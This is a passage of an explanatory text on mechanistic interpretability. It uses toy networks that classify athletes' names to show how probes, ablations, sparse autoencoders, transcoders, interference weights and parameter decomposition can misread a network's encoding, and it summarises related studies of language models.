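Bhagat and colleagues settled the compressed-computation case this way, because only one of the explanations predicted that the advantage would vanish without the mixing matrix. Nobody can yet write down complete candidate explanations for a language model, so researchers have to test single predictions, such as the exponent above 2 that error correction requires.

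### An unlabelled network for eight names

Suppose a network correctly classifies all 64 combinations of the eight athletes' names, but we don't know how it works. It could be the additive network with six neurons, the subtractive network with two, or the hybrid with four, which combines additive neurons 1 and 4 with a subtractive pair that uses only four scores. We could tell these three apart by counting neurons, but a trained network can contain unused or duplicate neurons, so we need tests that don't depend on size.

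The simplest measurement is how many neurons are active when the network receives a famous name. Three are active in the additive network, none in the subtractive network and one in the hybrid.

We can also train a probe to identify the athlete from the hidden activations. In the additive network, each athlete has a different codeword, so a probe can identify all eight. The subtractive network produces the same activations for all eight, so any probe gives them all the same answer and is right for only one. In the hybrid, the activations show only which half of the list the athlete is in, so a probe can get two of the eight right.

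If the probe succeeds, we can rule out the subtractive network, but we can't conclude that the network is additive. Six ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases would also give all eight athletes different activations more than 99 percent of the time, and a probe could then tell them apart.

A failed probe is conclusive here only because we know the activations are identical. In other cases, the fitting procedure may have missed a good probe. Borobia and colleagues fitted linear probes to networks trained on fourth-power error. In all 80 networks with at least 100 neurons, the probe they selected did worse on validation data than the network's own output layer, which is also a linear map, so the probe could have matched it.

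### Switching off one neuron

If we set neuron 1 of the additive network to zero, the four athletes on its list lose a vote. Their output becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the network rejects them. It accepts no wrong names, because removing a vote never raises the output. Zeroing any one of the other five neurons gives the same counts.

The subtractive network makes the opposite kind of error. Suppose its scores run from 1 to 8. Only the neuron that computes ReLU(s) lowers the output for combinations with a positive sum, and 28 of the 56 wrong combinations have a positive sum. If we switch that neuron off, the network accepts those 28 and still accepts all eight famous names.

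These counts depend on what replaces the neuron's output. Researchers often use its average instead of zero. The average of ReLU(s) over all 64 combinations is about 1.3. This constant counts against every name, so the subtractive network rejects them all, including the eight athletes. Neuron 1 in the additive network has an average of only 0.25, so that network still rejects four athletes and accepts no wrong names. Both networks now reject athletes without accepting wrong names, so the test no longer shows the clearest difference between them.

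Duplicate neurons can completely hide the effect of switching one off. If the subtractive network had three identical pairs of neurons, each with full-strength votes, switching off one neuron would not change any verdict, because the other two pairs would still reject every wrong name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It also cites evidence that redundant pathways compensate for ablations in real models.

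Adding a signal avoids this problem. We run the network on Peyton Ruth, choose an active neuron, and copy its output into a run on each famous name. An additive neuron pushes the network towards accepting a name, so the network still accepts all eight famous names. A subtractive neuron pushes it towards rejection, so it rejects all eight, even if it has three identical pairs. Copying activations from one input to another is called an interchange intervention. The codeword swap test on the network trained with fourth-power error works similarly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also concludes that interchange interventions separate explanations better than ablations do.

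### Changing the inputs, the weights and the list

We can run one test without looking inside the network, by setting the two input names to 2 instead of 1. Each additive neuron then outputs 3 when both names are on its list and 1 when only one is. Even Babe Jordan, which normally activates no neurons, gets a total of 6, and the additive network accepts all 56 wrong names. In the subtractive network, the scores of a famous name still cancel and every mismatch doubles, so the network continues to classify all 64 combinations correctly.

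If we add noise to the weights, we can learn more about the encoding from which names the network gets wrong than from its overall loss of accuracy. Suppose we change every input weight by a random amount, typically 10 percent of its size. The additive network's total for a famous name depends on six weights of equal size, so it typically changes by about 0.24. The margin is 0.5, so the network rejects any given athlete about 2 percent of the time. The subtractive network rejects the athlete with a score of 8 more than half the time, but almost never rejects the athlete with a score of 1.

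The list of names can also rule out some encodings. A network that accepts Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan but rejects DeAndre Phelps cannot rely on exact cancellation alone, however many subtractive pairs it has. It might use additive votes or a looser threshold on the sum. For a single subtractive pair, the list in which Michael has three shared last names rules out the looser threshold too. This test requires a network trained on such a list, so the result may not apply to one trained on eight separate names.

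### Why one neuron is not enough

The table collects the predictions. For the hybrid, some results depend on which neuron we choose.

| Test | Additive | Subtractive | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons on a famous name | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Athletes a probe can identify | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Set one neuron to zero | Rejects 4 of 8 famous names, accepts 0 of 56 wrong names | Rejects 0, accepts 28 | Additive neuron: rejects 4, accepts 0. Subtractive neuron: rejects 0, accepts 12 |
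| Copy an active neuron from Peyton Ruth into famous names | Accepts all 8 | Rejects all 8 | Additive neuron: accepts all 8. Subtractive neuron: rejects all 8 |
| Double the inputs | Accepts all 56 wrong names | No errors | Accepts 20 wrong names |
| 10 percent noise in the input weights | All athletes equally at risk | Athletes with high scores most at risk | Athletes with high scores most at risk |
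| Names shared between athletes | Possible with a codeword for each athlete | Impossible with exact cancellation | Possible if the additive neurons reject DeAndre Phelps |

If we switched off only neuron 1 in the hybrid, we would get exactly the counts we would expect from the additive network. If we switched off only a subtractive neuron, we would see errors in the direction we would expect from the subtractive network, but fewer of them. Either result would be correct for the neuron we tested but would mislead us about the network as a whole. We therefore have to test every neuron, and also groups of neurons in case some are redundant. The trained six-neuron network in *Computation in Superposition* was a hybrid, so this problem can also arise in networks that weren't designed to cause it.

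The fourth step of the procedure would also expose the mistake. Suppose someone claims that neurons 1 and 4 explain the hybrid. If we keep these two and switch off the subtractive pair, the network still accepts all eight famous names, so a test on famous names alone would find no error. But the network now also accepts 24 wrong names. It therefore agrees with the original on only 40 of the 64 combinations, while a rule that rejects every name would agree on 56.

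The same problem arises in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that it is hard to tell whether a computation researchers have identified is enough to produce the behaviour by itself or is one of several that produce it together.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general way to measure what an explanation leaves out. The researcher first lists a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain neuron were zero. The researcher then answers them using only the explanation, without running the network, and the average error is the explanation's score. If even the best explanation of a given type has a high error, the type is wrong. For our network, the questions should include wrong names and interventions on every neuron. If they covered only famous names, an explanation that leaves out half the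 mechanism would have zero error.

### Random networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When the model read 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could predict from its activations, with some success, whether a sentence was positive or negative.

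The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare the results. Twenty copies are enough for a simple test, because if the trained network were no different from the copies, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. This comparison would have shown that the identity probe is a weak test, since a random layer of six neurons usually passes it too.

### How close a code comes to the minimum interference

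Borobia and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to a measure of superposition itself. When F features share d dimensions and F is larger than d, no linear readout can remove all interference. If each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

To derive this, we put the readouts into an F × F table in which each row shows how one readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to F. Because every signal passes through only d dimensions, the squares of all the entries must then add up to at least F²/d. The diagonal contributes F to that sum, so the interference contributes at least F²/d − F. Dividing by the F(F − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the formula.

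For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the squared entries add up to at least 200. The diagonal contributes 100, which leaves at least 100 across the other 9,900 entries, or an average of at least 0.0101 each. So when one feature is active at strength 1, each of the other readouts is typically off by about 0.1. For three features in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.25, which equals the squared interference between directions 120 degrees apart, where each interference is −0.5.

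Random codes also come close to this minimum, so being close to it isn't evidence of learning. Borobia and colleagues prove that a code reaches the minimum exactly when all features have equal leverage. A feature's leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the best linear readout can separate that feature from the rest. The leverages always add up to d, and in a large random code they are all nearly equal.

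A code can reach the minimum average interference and still be useless. If 50 perpendicular directions each encode two features, nothing can distinguish the two features that share a direction. But each feature interferes fully with only one other and not at all with the remaining 98, so the average interference is 1/99, or 0.0101, which is the minimum.

Borobia and colleagues then examined 40 decoder matrices that others had released, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP layers of a language model. The table shows the interference under the best linear readout, relative to the theoretical minimum.

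| Code | Interference relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| Random directions, matched in size | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Released decoder matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Sparse autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

All 40 matrices had more interference than their random controls. The autoencoders in the last row, which were fitted to an untrained model, had less interference than those fitted to the trained version of the same model in all ten layers compared. Both sets used the same training recipe and data. The excess therefore seems to come mostly from what the model had learned, not from fitting an autoencoder, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

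The excess also does not measure quality. More interference makes a code harder to read linearly, but the researchers did not test whether this affects how well the autoencoders work. Unused directions in a decoder can also change the excess, even though they don't affect anything the autoencoder computes.

Another statistic does separate trained codes from random ones: the number of features that can be active before a weighted sum and a threshold can no longer detect some feature. Borobia and colleagues calculated this limit for 100 features and 50 neurons. It was typically four active features for networks trained on fourth-power error and three for random codes. Across the four widths tested, from 50 to 400 neurons, the ratio between the two measurements behind these limits fell from 1.42 to 1.18, so the trained networks' advantage may not persist at larger sizes. For the released matrices,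 detection was certain to fail for some feature at 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random controls.

These limits apply to the most vulnerable feature in the least favourable combination, so most features may remain readable well beyond them. The paper is a preprint, and its second version corrected three formal statements and withdrew two empirical findings from the first.

### When many explanations fit

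Even with good baselines, several explanations may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, then looked for ways to interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.
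- They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps of each. An assignment passed only if copying activations between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 assignments in total.

In total, there are about 45,700 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, and most are incompatible with one another. Choosing the simplest still left more than one. In further experiments with various logic gates, increasing each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second.

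XOR has only four possible inputs, so the data rule out few explanations. Most of the explanations also come from the first method, which checks whether an interpretation is consistent with the activations but does not test it by intervention. Fewer explanations may fit a network that performs a more demanding task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off.

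The problem persisted on a larger task. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each reproduced the output. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, and they acknowledge that language models may behave differently.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one if it lets people predict or control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that their explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network.

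*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes a similar position to Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability by its success on practical tasks chosen to advance a larger goal. The paper objects that success on one dataset does not determine which features will still work on another. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. An explanation that is good enough for one purpose may therefore stop being good enough when the data changes, even if the network stays the same.

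*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the right explanation depends on its purpose, but recommends that researchers keep the random baselines and report every explanation that passes their tests instead of choosing one. This seems the better policy for encodings. An investigator can reject the subtractive network without finding a unique explanation, because its predictions differ from those of the other candidates. But the two descriptions of the additive network, as codewords for eight athletes or as checks on six bit values, both pass every test in the prediction table because they describe the same arithmetic. The tests can therefore support the claim that the network adds votes, but they can't establish that it uses superposition.

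## What a wrong assumption about the encoding does to interpretability tools

The tests for the name networks began with several candidate encodings, but most interpretability tools assume one, because they can only produce descriptions of a particular form. If a network uses a different encoding, the tool often still returns a description that fits the data well, so the mistake is easy to miss.

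### A count on a curve

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, suit superposition but work less well for a low-dimensional encoding. For the neuron that numbers sixteen coloured shapes from 0 to 15, an autoencoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly with one direction of varying strength, but no direction stands for red squares. In the subtractive name network, all eight athletes produce the activations (0, 0), which an autoencoder can reconstruct with no active directions.

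Language models also use encodings between these extremes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model needs the current line's character count, but its input doesn't include token lengths.

The average activations for values of this count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, because it only needs a direction along which the count rises steadily, and a curve can have such a direction while it bends in others. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

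The curve has two advantages over a straight line. On a straight line, 150 clearly separated positions would require some very large activations, but points on a curve can be far apart and still be at similar distances from the origin. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the text line. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them, and the product of two single numbers grows as either one grows, rather than peaking when they match. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and its score then peaks shortly before the end of the text line.

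Gurnee and colleagues also applied a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 10 million features, ten of which covered the curve. One was active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once. Combining neighbouring features reproduced all 150 points closely, with slight kinks.

The number of pieces can depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose the points lie on a circle with a radius of 1, and the dictionary may use only one direction at a time. With 10 evenly spaced directions, the largest error is 0.31. With 20 it is 0.16, and with 40 it is 0.08. A larger dictionary could keep cutting the circle into smaller pieces, each of which would look like a separate feature. But in practice, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, although some features split further according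 to line width.

The researchers regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same object. The features show which range the count is in. The curve also shows the order of the counts, and it reduces the comparison with the line width to one rotation. Describing that comparison with features means listing the interactions between every count feature and every width feature, extra work that the researchers call a "complexity tax". They could also change where the model broke a line by replacing the count's position on the curve, so the model uses the curve.

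The pieces are still useful for finding such structures. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress until they used dictionary features to find which quantities the model tracks. For steps that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, they relied on features alone, because nobody knows which variables would describe a curve there. Counting the pieces as separate items of knowledge would be a mistake, since these ten features describe a single number.

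### Replacement layers that compute something else

A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output using a few active features. It replaces a computation instead of describing activations, so it can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism.

In the additive name network, six neurons together give each famous name three votes. A transcoder trained only on famous names could learn eight features, one for each athlete, that each contribute 3. It would match every output in its training data with one active feature instead of three, so training that rewards having few active features would favour it. An investigator would then wrongly conclude that the network uses a local encoding. For Peyton Ruth, who isn't one of the eight athletes, the transcoder would predict no votes, while the network produces two.

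*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this kind of error experimentally. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs at 1 and all others at 0. The transcoder learned an additional feature, with no counterpart in the original layer, that recognises this example and produces its entire output.

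Suppose this feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, applies ReLU and sends the result to the first three outputs. For the repeated example, it gives the correct output (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder has combined into one feature three calculations that the original layer does independently.

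The proposed remedy uses this difference. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. Comparing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so he compared the effects of small input changes in random directions. The penalty removed the false feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

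Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A transcoder can still imitate the right Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a network spreads a feature over ten shared neurons, its Jacobian also includes small effects from everything else those neurons represent, which a good description should leave out.

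Olah also points out that an ordinary transcoder's errors are limited because it has to match the model's real activations after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since each of its features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of logical functions with a known mechanism, that the transcoder can replace a calculation in several steps with a sum of single-step calculations that produces the same behaviour. For a model like Pythia, which seems to recognise names gradually over several layers, a cross-layer transcoder could wrongly suggest a single lookup.

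### Connections that superposition creates

Even an investigator with the right list of features can misread the weights between them. The investigator can calculate the connection from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one by multiplying the matrices in between. If the features share dimensions along the way, some of these connections are only by-products of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

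With the three features in two dimensions, for example, the network only has to copy each feature, so every feature should have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. Because the directions overlap, the weights between different features are −0.5. Someone reading these weights might conclude that each feature suppresses the other two, although the task contains no such rule.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference weights:

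- The interference is the difference between the actual weight and the weight the network would ideally have if it did not need superposition. In the example, the ideal weight is 0, so all of the −0.5 is interference.
- A weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. In the example, removing the −0.5 would correct the readouts when two features are active together.

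They then trained two toy networks on the same copying task from different random starting points. The useful weights were large in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two kinds.

Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss doesn't scale to large models, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs. Measures that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect on real inputs, looked promising in the toy network. These preliminary results rest on the assumption that the investigator already has the right features.

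In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on text and code. They expanded these parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" supports "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes that prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

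Large weights can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to sensible continuations. But size is a worse guide than how much a weight changes the model's predictions, so Turner and colleagues ranked weights by that effect. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

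However, this did not make the model easy to read. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and 15 percent of 331 million is still about 50 million. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing this model, and that better units would need fewer connections.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights rather than a dictionary of activations. It splits the weights into simple, rarely needed parts that add up to the original weights. The method allows for superposition because a matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns. But it assumes that the network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. If a network used all of them on every input, the method could not separate them.

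Braun and colleagues built their 50-neuron network to test the first version of the method. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. Each one reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. For each input, a small trained network estimates which of these matrices matter. The method then weakens the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

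Many ways of splitting the weights can give nearly the right output, so researchers need test networks whose mechanisms they already know. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the new version found five parts, one for each feature's direction. When the researchers inserted an extra matrix that passes both dimensions on unchanged, the new version correctly split that matrix into two parts instead of one per feature.

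The 50-neuron network was a less certain test. The first version had split the network's output weights into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. The new version found a single mechanism that the network uses for every feature, and Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong. But when they pushed the new version too hard to use few parts, it also split the output weights into roughly one part per feature. A researcher who didn't know what to expect could have accepted either answer. The mixing term also made this network a less suitable test than it had seemed.

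Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides weakening supposedly unimportant parts at random, this version searches for the combination of weakened parts that does the most damage, which matters when parts cancel each other out.

In the subtractive name network, Peyton contributes +2 and Manning −2. If we remove both weights, the sum stays 0 and the network still accepts Peyton Manning, so neither weight seems necessary. If we remove only Manning's weight, the sum is 2 and the network rejects the name. A method that only removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would therefore miss the mechanism, while one that removes different combinations of parts would find it.

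The decomposition of the language model has about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 matter for each token. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

When each method used its usual training objective, the decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did at equal numbers of active parts. With matched objectives, it was no longer consistently better. The researchers also used the parts to edit how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the expected effect.

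Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can still disrupt the model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, on a scale where switching off all weight matrices gives about 67. The difference was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. They note that complete robustness may not be desirable. Some parts also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input.

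### Comparing two networks

Superposition also affects comparisons between networks. Researchers often give two networks the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) examines three common measures. Representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Linear regression tests how well one network's activations predict the other's.

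All three depend on how the features share neurons as well as on which features are present. Suppose two networks represent the same n features in m neurons each, using independent random directions. For uncorrelated features, the first two measures give a score of about

m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is only 0.09, although the networks represent exactly the same features. If two other networks have 400 neurons and 1,000 features each but share only half of their features, the same calculation gives ½ × 400/1,400, or 0.14. The networks with less in common get the higher score. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in simulations.

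A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that two networks represent different things. If the features are sparse enough, an investigator can recover and compare them instead. In simulations, sparse autoencoders restored much of the lost similarity without access to the true features.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of trained vision models, and most comparisons gave higher scores with autoencoder features than with raw activations. This evidence is weaker because they trained each pair's autoencoders jointly to reconstruct both models' activations from either model's features. Some of the improvement may come from this training rather than from undoing superposition.

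### Asking what a model knows

A failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. For example, a probe for identity fails on the subtractive name network, even though that network classifies every name correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model predicted line breaks well, but their early probes targeted quantities that it does not represent cleanly, and they didn't expect it to represent line width only at the line breaks. A failed probe is evidence about one quantity, at one place in the network, in the form the probe can read. Before concluding that a model doesn't know something, an investigator should also try other layers, tokens and types of probe, and check whether the model can use the information.

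Removing knowledge is difficult for a related reason. Suppose a network contains both hand-built name networks and accepts a name if either of them does. An editor who wants it to forget Peyton Manning removes "Manning" from the lists of neurons 1, 3 and 5. The additive part now gives the name no votes, and a probe on its six neurons would not detect the athlete. But the subtractive part still accepts the name, so the whole network does too.

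Edits to language models may fail in this way, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. Chughtai and colleagues found that several independent mechanisms contribute to factual recall, so an edit that weakens one of them may leave the others strong enough to produce the answer.

A wrong assumption about the encoding can also cause an edit to add false knowledge. Suppose the network is purely subtractive, and the editor changes Manning's score from −2 to −3. Peyton Manning now sums to −1, so the network rejects the name, as intended. But Michael has a score of +3, so Michael Manning now sums to 0, and the network accepts it. Weakening Manning's weights in the additive network could not have this effect, because it can only remove votes. The editor would notice the new error only by testing "Manning" with other first names as well.
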